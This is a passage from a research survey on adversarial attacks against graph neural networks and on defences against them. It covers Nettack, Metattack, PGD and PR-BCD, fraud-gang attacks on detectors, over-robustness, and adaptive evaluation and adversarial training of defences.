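Nettack, the 2018 method of Zügner and colleagues, makes the problem manageable by simplifying the model. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between the layers, so its class scores are just $P^2XW$, where $P$ is the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix and $W$ holds the trained weights. For a target node $v$ currently in class $c_0$, the attacker tries to maximise

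$$\max_{c \neq c_0}\,[P^2XW]_{vc} - [P^2XW]_{vc_0}$$

which is the lead of the best wrong class over the current one. Once it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the node. The attacker calculates this lead for every permitted change, makes the best change, and repeats until the budget runs out. Nettack also rules out edge changes that would noticeably alter the distribution of node degrees, and feature changes that would create unlikely combinations, such as words that rarely appear together.

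Nettack is fast because changing one edge affects few entries of $P^2$, and a short formula updates each of them without recalculating the whole matrix. Its scores are also exact for the surrogate model, whereas a gradient only estimates the effect of adding an edge. Zügner and colleagues found cases where the gradient had the wrong sign.

A greedy search never reconsiders a choice, so it can miss changes that only work in combination. The method also ignores the effect of retraining while it searches, although its developers tested the changes it found on retrained models. It handles only one target at a time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) adapted it to attack all nodes, but the adapted version failed to finish within three days on two of the paper's three graphs.

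### Gradients through training

Zügner and Günnemann's own method, Metattack, tackles the two-level problem directly. Training is a series of small steps,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(\hat{A}, X)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step depends on the graph, so the final weights do too. Applying the chain rule back through all the steps gives the meta-gradient, which estimates how the loss *after training* would respond to a change in each entry of $\hat{A}$. The attacker flips the most promising entry, trains the surrogate again and repeats. The attacker doesn't know the test labels, so the strongest version first predicts them with the surrogate and treats the predictions as true.

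An experiment on Cora-ML shows why it matters to account for training. After Metattack changed 25% of the edges, a model trained on the clean graph lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when applied to the altered one. But a model trained on the altered graph classified only about half of the nodes correctly, even on the clean graph. The changes did almost all of their damage by making training produce worse weights, so a test without retraining would have missed that damage.

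The method uses a lot of computing time and memory because it needs a gradient for every pair of nodes and a record of the whole training run. This limits it to about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. Versions that don't trace the gradient back through training use less time and memory, but they were weaker on average.

### Treating edges as probabilities

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, made gradient descent usable by letting each potential change take any value between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of making that change. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves all the values in the direction that harms the model. After each move, if the values add up to more than the budget, PGD subtracts the same amount from each, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

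For example, suppose the budget is one edge and a gradient step gives three candidates the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The sum is 1.6, which is over the budget, so the projection subtracts 0.25 from each value and sets the negative result to zero, leaving 0.65, 0.35 and 0. After the last step, the attacker samples discrete graphs using the final values as probabilities, discards any that exceed the budget, and keeps the most damaging one. Xu and colleagues used 20 samples.

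PGD considers all changes together and can reverse an early choice, which a greedy search can't do. With 5% of edges changed on Cora and the weights fixed, PGD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 81.8% to 72.0%, while a greedy attack reduced it to 74.8%. However, a model's response to 0.65 of an edge may not predict well how it responds to a whole one, and PGD still has to store a value for every pair of nodes.

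Xu and colleagues also devised a poisoning version that alternates between updating the edges and updating the weights. It did slightly better than Metattack on Cora and about the same on the citation graph Citeseer. However, they caution that the retrained weights may have been poor, which would exaggerate the damage.

### Sampling blocks of edges

Storing every pair of nodes takes too much memory on large graphs. According to *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, a full adjacency matrix takes 1.56 gigabytes for PubMed, a citation graph with 19,700 nodes, and 24 terabytes for Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes. The same paper introduced projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on a random block of node pairs. After each step, it keeps the pairs with high probabilities and replaces the rest with new random ones. Memory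 use then depends on the size of the block instead of on the square of the number of nodes.

The search covers only a small part of a large graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around a particular defence, on the citation graph arXiv. The attack uses blocks of a million node pairs for 200 rounds. The graph has about 14 billion pairs, so the search would cover at most 1.4% of them even if it replaced the whole block every round. This limited coverage seems to matter little on small graphs, where PR-BCD did about as much damage as PGD. Block size has more effect on larger graphs, though running more rounds can compensate. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends PR-BCD to poisoning.

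Global attacks also need a suitable loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, lowering this probability from 10% to 1% for a node that is already misclassified raises the loss by 2.3 but leaves accuracy unchanged. Lowering it from 55% to 45% for another node raises the loss by only 0.2 but produces a new error. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can therefore waste much of the budget on nodes the model already gets wrong. PR-BCD instead uses losses that favour nodes close to the decision boundary, which doubled the damage on some graphs.

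All four methods are approximate. If one finds a damaging change, the model is vulnerable, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. The model's accuracy after an attack is therefore only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy.

### The first results

The early papers all tested their attacks on undefended GCNs. The table shows accuracy before and after each attack. For Nettack, accuracy is the share of the chosen target nodes that the model classified correctly.

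| Attack | Type | Budget | Cora or Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs (political blogs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack (2018) | Poisoning, local | Target's degree + 2 | 90% → 1% | 88% → 2% | 93% → 6% |
| Metattack (2019) | Poisoning, global | 5% of edges | 83.4% → 75.5% | 71.5% → 65.4% | 93.6% → 77.5% |
| PGD (2019) | Evasion, global | 5% of edges | 81.8% → 72.0% | 71.1% → 62.9% | not tested |
| PR-BCD (2021) | Evasion, global | 10% of edges | 82.7% → 64.5% | not in this comparison | not tested |

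Nettack's results look the most dramatic, but its budget was large. It allowed two more changes than the target has links, enough to give the target more false neighbours than true ones. With that budget, even linking the target to random nodes of other classes cut the share of targets classified correctly on Cora-ML to 61%. Nettack's influencer attack, which chose its changes carefully but made them through five of the target's neighbours, did less damage, leaving 67% classified correctly.

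Metattack's result on Cora-ML took about 400 edge changes. For comparison, Zügner and Günnemann made the same number of random changes that removed links within classes and added links between them. This reduced accuracy only to 82.0%, even though it used the true labels of all the nodes. Linking nodes of different classes helps an attack, and about 71% of Metattack's changes did so, but the choice of which nodes to link matters much more. Zügner and Günnemann looked for a pattern in the path lengths, degrees and positions of the added edges and found only slight tendencies.

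### Newer tests and larger graphs

Ngo and colleagues reran seven attacks, including a simple baseline of their own, on models they had tuned as a practitioner would. They attacked only nodes that the model had classified correctly. On Cora, changing one edge made a GCN misclassify 13% of these nodes when the baseline chose the edge, and between 26% and 32% with the other attacks. The baseline picks edges using only node degrees and features. With five changes, the strongest attacks succeeded on about 70% of the nodes they targeted on Cora and Citeseer.

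Poisoning did more damage than evasion. Across three citation graphs and four models, Nettack's average success with one edge was 27.8% for evasion and 32.5% for poisoning. Some of the difference may come from retraining. The targets included nodes that the model had classified correctly by only a narrow margin, and a retrained model can misclassify such nodes without any attack.

How robust a model appears can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, changing one edge fooled a GCN on 2% of targets when Nettack chose the edge and on 70% when PR-BCD chose it. Testing with Nettack alone would have made the model look very robust.

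Ngo and colleagues also found that nodes with many links resisted all the attacks on the citation graphs, with average error rates between 5% and 28%. Zügner and colleagues had found that nodes with over 100 links were almost as easy to fool as other nodes. The results differ because Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five changes per node, while Nettack originally allowed more changes for nodes with more links.

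On arXiv, which has 169,000 nodes, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours. The strongest was SGA, from *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020). It searches a small subgraph around the target. SGA fooled a GCN on 37% of targets with one change and 59% with five, compared with 23% and 39% for PR-BCD. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* reports the opposite ranking on the same graph. When changes were limited to a quarter of the target's number of links, PR-BCD succeeded on 92% of targets and SGA on 58%. In that paper, PR-BCD had direct access to the model under attack, whereas Ngo and colleagues ran it on a surrogate. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

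Large graphs don't seem to be safer. With the same budget of a quarter of the links, attacks fooled a GCN on only 38% of targets in the small Cora-ML graph. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered a GNN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a network that ignores the graph.

### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets each node use information from every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. Most designs supply the graph's structure through positional encodings, numbers that describe a node's place in the graph, such as its shortest-path distance to other nodes. PGD and PR-BCD don't work directly on these models because they use fractional edges, such as 0.4 of an edge, while shortest-path distance is defined only for whole edges.

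In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) solved this for five designs by building versions that accept fractional edges but give the same output as the original on any graph without them. To measure distances, they gave an edge of weight $w$ a length of $1/w$, so an ordinary edge has length 1 and a missing edge is infinitely long. An edge of weight 0.4 has length 2.5, for which the model uses the average of what it learned for distances 2 and 3. They could then run PR-BCD as usual.

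Foth and colleagues' most realistic test used models that detect fake news from the tree of users who retweeted a story. The attack added users from other trees. Changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy, which in a tree of average size means adding one to three users. On this task, a GCN was more robust than some of the transformers. But when the task was to assign nodes in artificial graphs to clusters, the transformers were consistently more robust than the message-passing models when few changes were allowed. Foth and colleagues therefore leave open which type is more robust after ordinary training.

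These tests covered only small graphs, averaging at most 131 nodes, because the computation most transformers need grows with the square of the number of nodes. One transformer, SAN, was surprisingly robust on the fake-news data, but the search for damaging changes may have missed some of its weaknesses. It clearly did so on a set of Reddit discussions, where changes designed to fool a GCN did more damage to SAN than changes designed for SAN itself.

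## Should a reliable model ignore every small change?

Most robustness tests count a changed prediction as a failure, on the assumption that no change within the budget alters the correct answer. This assumption comes from work on images, where people can see that a photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat. Nobody can check a graph of thousands of nodes by eye, and a new link may be real evidence about a node. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a quantum computing paper in Citeseer labeled Physics. When new citations linked it to computer science, its true label became Computer Science, and a GCN correctly changed its prediction.

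A budget that is small for a whole graph can also be large for one node. On Cora, a 5% budget allows 263 edge changes. The average paper has only about four links, and an attacker may concentrate all the changes on a single paper.

### Calculating when the right answer changes

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested the assumption on random graphs from the CSBM. Because they chose how classes shape the features and links, they could calculate the most likely class of any node from its features, its links and the other nodes' labels. The Bayes classifier, which always picks this class, is as accurate as any classifier can be. They treat its answer as the correct one.

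Let $f$ be the model under test, $g$ the Bayes classifier, $G$ the original graph and $\hat{G}$ the altered one, and suppose that $f$ and $g$ agree about a node in $G$. The model can then go wrong in two ways:

- **Adversarial example:** $g(\hat{G}) = g(G)$ but $f(\hat{G}) \neq f(G)$. The correct answer stays the same and the model changes its prediction.
- **Over-robust example:** $g(\hat{G}) \neq g(G)$ but $f(\hat{G}) = f(G)$. The correct answer changes and the model keeps its old prediction.

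Ordinary tests look only for changed predictions, so they count over-robustness as a success.

A small example shows where the line falls. Suppose that there are two classes, A and B, and that we know the labels of a node's neighbours. The log-odds that the node belongs to A are

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = s + (n_A - n_B)\,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

where $s$ is the evidence from the node's own features, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are its numbers of neighbours in each class, and $p$ and $q$ are the chances of a link within and between classes. The formula ignores the evidence from absent links. In the sparse graphs that Gosch and colleagues used, that evidence changes the effect of an added link by less than half a percent.

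Let $p/q = 4$, so each link counts for $\log 4 = 1.386$, and let the features favour A with $s = 1$. The node starts with three neighbours in A, and someone adds links to nodes in B.

| Links to B added | Log-odds of A | Probability of A | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.16 | 99% | A |
| 1 | 3.77 | 98% | A |
| 2 | 2.39 | 92% | A |
| 3 | 1.00 | 73% | A |
| 4 | −0.39 | 40% | B |

A model that switches to B after one, two or three added links makes a mistake. After the fourth, the log-odds are $1 + (3-4) \times 1.386 = -0.386$, so B is now more likely and a model that still predicts A is wrong. Removing a link to A has the same effect as adding a link to B, so an attacker could also make B more likely by removing two links to A and adding two to B.

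### How many nodes cross the line

Gosch and colleagues generated 1,000-node graphs in which each node had about as many links within and between classes as a node in Cora. They added new nodes, linked each to several nodes of the other class, and checked whether these links changed the Bayes classifier's answer. They repeated this for different values of $K$, the distance between the two classes' average features in standard deviations. The table shows the share of nodes whose correct label changed.

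| | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy without links | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Label changed by 1 link | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Label changed by 2 links | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Label changed by 4 links | 73.0% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Label changed by degree + 2 links | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

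The last row uses the budget with which Nettack cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML targets to 1%. On a CSBM graph with $K = 1$, adding that many links to the other class would change the best possible classifier's answer for nearly every node. If Cora-ML is at all similar, much of that drop in accuracy may not reflect a flaw in the GCN. Tests with a single change give stronger evidence of a flaw. By changing one edge, the stronger attacks in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark fooled a GCN on over a quarter of Cora targets, well above any figure in the one-link row. The comparison is rough, because the CSBM graphs have two classes and Cora has seven.

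### How over-robust are GNNs?

Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness by counting how many changes a model withstood at each node, relative to the node's degree, and calculating the share of this robustness that lay beyond the point where the correct answer changed. With $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3% for a GCN. The GCN and the other GNNs all scored close to the test's maximum, which is the score of a network that ignores all links.

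The test connected each target to the nodes of the other class whose features most resembled the target's own. These links barely affect a GCN's prediction. The Bayes classifier has access to the classes of these neighbours, while a GCN receives only their misleading features, so part of the gap comes from missing information rather than poor use of it. When Gosch and colleagues combined the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, over-robustness fell to 20.9% with no loss of accuracy. Under Nettack, which picks links that strongly affect a GCN's prediction, over-robustness was 11.4%. The same GCN can therefore change its prediction too early or too late, depending on the features of the new neighbours.

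Gosch and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness do not conflict for a newly added node if two kinds of error count: changing a prediction when the true label stays the same, and keeping it when the true label changes. The Bayes classifier is then the most accurate model and makes neither error. The usual definition of robustness counts only the first error, so a model that gives every node the same label is perfectly robust, which can make accuracy and robustness seem to conflict. The proof assumes that the model can represent the Bayes classifier, and Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs can.

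The practical consequences for comparing models are milder than the percentages suggest. Gosch and colleagues found that the usual measure ranked the models in the same order as their corrected one under strong attacks, but the order could change considerably under weak attacks.

The evidence from real graphs is indirect because nobody has a Bayes classifier for them. On Cora-ML, a typical paper with one link kept its predicted label until the researchers had added more than ten links to papers from another field. They suspect over-robustness among the nodes that withstood the most added links. That is plausible, but a paper whose words clearly identify its subject might rightly keep its label after ten links to another field.

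Another way to avoid the problem is to choose a task whose correct answer can be computed. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tests models on counting small patterns, such as cycles of four nodes, so the correct count can be recomputed after every change. This removes the doubt about labels, but most GNNs are used for tasks very different from counting cycles.

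### Real evidence and faked links

The CSBM calculation assumes that every link arose naturally, which is reasonable when a paper gains four real citations. But a fraudster who creates four links to honest customers is still a fraudster, and a classifier that treats those links as natural gives the wrong answer. In that case, the model should keep its prediction even past the point where the calculation would change it. Whether a model should ignore a change therefore depends partly on who could have made it and why.

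### What "unnoticeable" has meant

Researchers have often required attacks to be unnoticeable, meaning a defender who inspects the altered graph would see nothing odd. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (2022) describes the usual criteria as heuristic limits, such as those on the number of edges or the range of the features. Nettack, for example, limits changes to the degree distribution. For attacks that add nodes, *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proposes a further limit on changes in homophily, so that the new links look natural.

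None of these checks guarantees that the correct labels stay the same. Gosch and colleagues give a counterexample for the degree check. Swapping the ends of a link between two A nodes and a link between two B nodes produces two links that each join an A node to a B node. Every node keeps its degree, but repeating the swap turns a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one.

The checks are also poor at catching attacks. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined four statistical tests based on degrees, links among a node's neighbours, and homophily. They used PGD to propose four times as many edges as the budget allowed, then kept the ones that changed the test score least. On Cora, this cut the scores by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. The scores stayed near zero until the number of added edges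 reached about 5% to 12% of the graph's original total, so attacks at most budgets used in the literature would go undetected.

Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, found something similar on synthetic payment networks. Keeping the numbers of two- and three-step payment loops nearly constant reduced the attacker's damage by less than one point.

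Jo and colleagues propose training a GNN to tell original edges from added ones and using its success rate to measure how noticeable the change is. This measure is harder to evade and closer to what a serious defender would do. It still measures whether someone could detect the change, not whether the change alters the correct answer.

### What real attackers can do

Ngo and colleagues call white-box access a strong and often unrealistic assumption. Assuming that an attacker can edit any edge is just as doubtful, since *PEANUT* describes changes to existing users or relationships as generally infeasible in social networks and recommendation systems.

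Papers on particular applications describe attackers with narrower powers. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the attacker controls a few compromised computers. They can open harmless connections from those machines or add new machines to the network, but they can't edit the graph's features and don't know which ones the detector uses. The fraudster in *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) chooses the features and links of a new node but controls nothing around it. One tactic is to link the node to the ten best-connected legitimate nodes. According to *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, small and realistic changes to account details can significantly weaken a detector, so some attackers don't need links at all.

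An attacker's costs matter as well as their abilities. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, point out that reviewing a popular product creates a link almost for free, while reusing an established account is costly. They gave each type of link its own cost and compared fraud detectors that use the graph with similar ones that ignore it. Under attack, the graph-based detectors did worse in 58 of 90 settings.

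Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim measured the losses in AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fraud case above a random honest one. On YelpChi, a graph of online reviews, the AUC of a GCN with separate weights for each link type fell from 0.915 to 0.043 when links through a shared user were cheap. A network that ignored the links scored 0.836 throughout. Nodes with few links were again the most vulnerable. In a graph of companies, 70% to 91% of the fraudulent firms had no links of a given type, so a single new link determined the whole neighbourhood average for that type. However, the prices are invented scenarios, and Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim warn against reading the results as estimates for any deployed system.

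### Attacks by fraud gangs

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated gangs that add new nodes to make their members look innocent. They tested their attack, MonTi, on graphs of fake news, spam reviews and medical insurance fraud. The gang sees the graph and some labels but not the detector, so it trains a GCN as a surrogate. MonTi then generates the features and links of all the new nodes together. On the news and review graphs, the gang could add roughly one node for every 20 in the gang and its immediate neighbourhood, with a cap for large gangs. On the insurance graph, it could add one for every five.

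The table shows the share of gang nodes that three specialised fraud detectors mistook for honest ones, before and after the attack.

| Detector | Fake news | Spam reviews | Insurance fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

GAGA, which aggregates neighbours in groups, held up much better on the first two graphs than CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which filter suspicious neighbours one at a time. Larger gangs were harder to catch. On the news graph, MonTi raised CARE-GNN's error rate from 48% to 59% for the smallest gangs and from 55% to 99% for the largest.

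Sophisticated optimisation explains only part of the damage. When Choi and colleagues kept MonTi's features but chose the new nodes' links at random, CARE-GNN still missed 80% of the gang nodes on the news graph. But the detectors already missed many of these nodes before the attack.

Heijmans and colleagues limited the attacker differently in a test on simulated bank transfers. A money launderer could redirect only their own illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts. The payments stay illicit wherever they go, so redirecting them doesn't change their correct labels. With half of the payments redirected, the area under the detector's precision–recall curve fell by up to a fifth. With 5% or fewer redirected, it fell by less than 5%. The launderer in this test knew the detector's weights, so a real one would probably achieve less.

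### Why test for the worst case anyway?

Heijmans and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that a worst-case test gives a conservative estimate for weaker attackers. A model that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it also withstands one who knows less, provided the weaker attacker can make only the same changes. A test that edits links between existing nodes therefore doesn't show whether the model withstands attackers who add new nodes.

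Worst-case tests can also be useful when there is no attacker. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* treats adversarial robustness as a measure of how well a model generalises to inputs close to those it has seen. The *Robust Machine Learning* page of a research group at the Technical University of Munich lists faulty sensors and measurement errors, as well as deliberate manipulation, as reasons to want robust models. Gosch and colleagues add that in safety-critical uses, a model needs to behave correctly even in rare cases.

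Passing a worst-case test is more informative about accidental faults than failing one. If no set of five changed links can cause an error, five random link faults can't either. But even if some set can, random faults may almost never produce it, as the small effect of random false links in the CSBM example suggests.

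## Do defences against altered graphs work?

Most published defences give much less protection than their developers reported, and some give none against an attacker who takes them into account. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues sorted 49 defences by what they change. Eleven clean the graph before the model uses it, 20 change the training, and 18 change the architecture, usually so that suspicious edges count for less. Nearly all of the 49 deal with altered edges rather than altered features.

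### Cleaning the graph

Attackers tend to link nodes with different features, and Jaccard-GCN uses this to decide which edges to remove. It scores each edge between two papers by dividing the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. It then deletes every edge that scores at or below a threshold and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. With a threshold of 0.05, two papers of 20 words each keep their edge if they share five words, which gives a score of $5/35 = 0.14$, but the edge is deleted if they share only one, which gives $1/39 = 0.03$.

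SVD-GCN ignores the features and looks for edges that don't fit the overall pattern of links. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size, and keeps only the largest $r$:

$$A = U\Sigma V^\top \approx U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top$$

Suppose a graph has two groups of five nodes, with every pair inside a group linked and one false edge between the groups. An approximation that keeps two patterns gives the true edges a weight of about 0.8 and the false edge about 0.3. The developers chose this approach because Nettack's changes mostly affect the small patterns that the approximation discards.

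Pro-GNN starts from the graph it receives and alternates between training a GCN and adjusting the edge weights in the adjacency matrix. It adjusts them to improve predictions, favour links between nodes with similar features and keep the graph close to the original. After each adjustment, it shrinks the matrix's singular values and then the individual weights towards zero, which leaves a simpler graph with fewer edges.

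### Changing the training or the architecture

GRAND changes how the model is trained. It sets all the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero, averages the features over neighbourhoods of several sizes, and passes the result to an ordinary neural network. It repeats this with different random choices and penalises the network when its predictions differ, which discourages it from depending on any one neighbour.

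GNNGuard changes the architecture by adding a step before each layer that compares the current representations of the two nodes on every edge. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. It drops edges with a similarity below 0.1 and gives more weight to similar neighbours. It also carries over part of each weight from the previous layer.

Soft-Median-GDC first replaces each node's links with weighted links to the 64 nodes that short random walks from it reach most often. This is the "GDC" step. It then replaces the average with the Soft Median, which weights each neighbour by $e^{-c/T}$, where $c$ is the neighbour's distance from the median of the neighbourhood and $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the earlier example, the plain average of $-4, 1, 1, 1$ was $-0.25$. With $T = 1$, the Soft Median gives the false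 neighbour a weight of 0.007 and the others a weight of 1, so the result is 0.99.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Developers had almost always tested such defences by finding changes that fool an ordinary GCN and then running the defended model on the same altered graph. This tests the defence only against changes meant for a different model. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead designed an adaptive attack for each of seven defences, the six above and RGCN, which gives less weight to features with high estimated uncertainty. They chose the defences before running any experiments, taking one from each main category, usually the most cited.

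They tested evasion and poisoning attacks on Cora ML and Citeseer, using five random splits of each dataset and targeting both single nodes and the whole test set. They tuned every defence to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the clean graph, and tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. Tuning the GCN matters because a badly configured one would make any defence look useful.

Many defences contain a step that blocks the gradient. A hard threshold, for instance, has a gradient of zero for every edge it removes, which gives a gradient-based attack no information about those edges. Evaluators can get around this by softening or removing the step while searching for an attack, then restoring it to measure the damage.

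Mujkanovic and colleagues took about three days to break SVD-GCN and half an hour to break Jaccard-GCN. The gradient of SVD-GCN's decomposition is very unstable, so they replaced it with a score for how much of each new edge would survive the low-rank approximation. The large patterns that the approximation keeps are concentrated on a few nodes, and edges to those nodes pass through almost intact. Links to nodes with many neighbours were especially effective. Changing 2% of the edges on Cora ML cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%, far lower than that of an undefended GCN.

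### Measuring robustness over many budgets

A defence can look good at one budget and poor at another. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy under the strongest attack they found at each budget and measured the area under the curve. For attacks on the whole test set they used the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

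Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses the node features and ignores the links. The integral stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the two accuracies are equal. They then rescale the result so that 0% corresponds to the MLP's accuracy and 100% to perfect accuracy.

The MLP's accuracy is a natural cutoff because changes to the edges cannot affect it. Once an attack pushes a GNN below that accuracy, ignoring the graph is a better defence than the one under test. Without this cutoff, the area would also depend on an arbitrary maximum budget.

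For example, suppose the MLP scores 65%. One model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 85% to 65% as the budget rises to 10% of edges, and another's falls in a straight line from 80% to 65% as the budget rises to 20%. Before rescaling, their areas are $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 \cdot 20 = 100$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 20 \cdot 15 = 150$. The second model's area is larger because it stays above the MLP up to a higher budget, though its lower accuracy on the clean graph reduces the difference.

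For attacks on single nodes, they used the ordinary area, since those attacks fooled nearly every target within the largest budget anyway.

### What the adaptive attacks found

The areas were 40% smaller on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Mujkanovic and colleagues say robustness was overstated by 40%, but a 40% fall means the old figure was about 1.7 times the new one. The fall is in area, not in percentage points of accuracy, and the near-total collapse of SVD-GCN makes the average fall larger.

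The comparison with the tuned GCN is more damaging, because under attacks on the whole test set almost half the defences did worse than the GCN and most of the rest did about as well. GRAND and the Soft Median kept some advantage in some settings. GRAND did well on Citeseer but not on Cora ML. Most defences are developed on these two graphs, so a good result on one of them may not hold on other graphs.

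More accurate models also tended to be more robust, so these defences weren't buying robustness at the expense of accuracy.

### Why filters tuned to one attack fail

For several of these defences, the developers analysed the edges that one attack, often Nettack, adds to a graph. They found a property, such as low feature similarity, that separated those edges from genuine ones, and used it to filter edges. But the property is specific to that attack, which was not designed to avoid it. An attacker who knows about the filter can search only among edges that pass it.

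An attacker can get around Jaccard-GCN, which removes links between papers with too few words in common, by linking the target to papers from another field that happen to share enough words with it. The filter rules out many possible links, but Cora has millions of pairs of nodes and the attacker may need only one or two. Defences that add a term to the training loss have a similar weakness, because the attacker can add the same term to the attack.

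Filters also can't restore edges that an attacker deletes. Deleting edges was disproportionately effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median, whereas attacks on an undefended GCN mostly add edges, so a single altered graph is unlikely to expose the weaknesses of every defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues released their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, but SVD-GCN would partly pass this test if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it.

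### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't try to recognise false edges. It trains the model on the most damaging graph that an attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\hat{A}\,:\,\lVert \hat{A}-A\rVert_0 \le \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat{A}, X)\big)$$

Each round of adversarial training attacks the current model and then updates the weights on the altered graph. It is one of the few defences for image classifiers that have remained effective over time. On graphs it had seemed to give only modest gains, and Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that even those gains were misleading.

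Earlier studies, including the one by Xu and colleagues, used the transductive setting. In that setting, a model can be perfectly robust by storing the clean training graph and using it instead of any graph it receives later, but this defence is useless if new nodes can appear.

Something similar happened by accident in real training. The earlier methods also used self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes of the clean graph and a second model trains on those labels. On Cora, most of the gain came from this step, and adversarial training without it could reduce robustness. When Gosch and colleagues combined self-training with a very strong attack and a more flexible model, accuracy stayed almost constant however many edges they changed, because the model had memorised which label went with which features and did not use the graph.

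They made three changes. First, they kept the validation and test nodes out of training. Second, they replaced the GCN, whose averaging weights are fixed by the graph, with models that can learn how much to use neighbours at each distance. One of these, GPRGNN, computes its class scores as

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k P^k H$$

where $H$ is the output of an MLP applied to the features, $P$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and training sets the numbers $\gamma_k$. If only $\gamma_0$ is non-zero, the model is an MLP. Otherwise it can shift weight between a node's own features, its neighbours and nodes further away.

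Their third change was to limit the changes at each node, in addition to the total budget. With only a total budget, most of the nodes misclassified under attack had more altered links than original links. After that many changes, a node's correct label may have changed too, as the CSBM calculations in the previous section showed. On a small social network, GPRGNN learned to ignore nearly all the links when trained without a limit per node, but not when trained with one. Their attack, LR-BCD, extends PR-BCD by accepting the most promising changes first and skipping any that would exceed a node's limit.

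The table gives accuracy on Citeseer. Adversarial training used LR-BCD with a budget of 20% of edges, and both test attacks had direct access to the model.

| Model | Training | Clean graph | 25% of edges, limit per node | 25% of edges, no limit per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
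| Soft Median | Ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |

With the limit per node, the flexible architecture alone added 5.5 points to the GCN's accuracy under attack, and adversarial training alone added 10.9. Together they added 24.8, which supports the view that the GCN was too rigid to benefit fully from the training. On Pubmed, the same combination scored 74.7% under attack, compared with 52.8% for a GCN. On the heterophilous graph Squirrel, it raised accuracy under attack from 15.8% to 33.8% but lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 42.0% to 37.8%.

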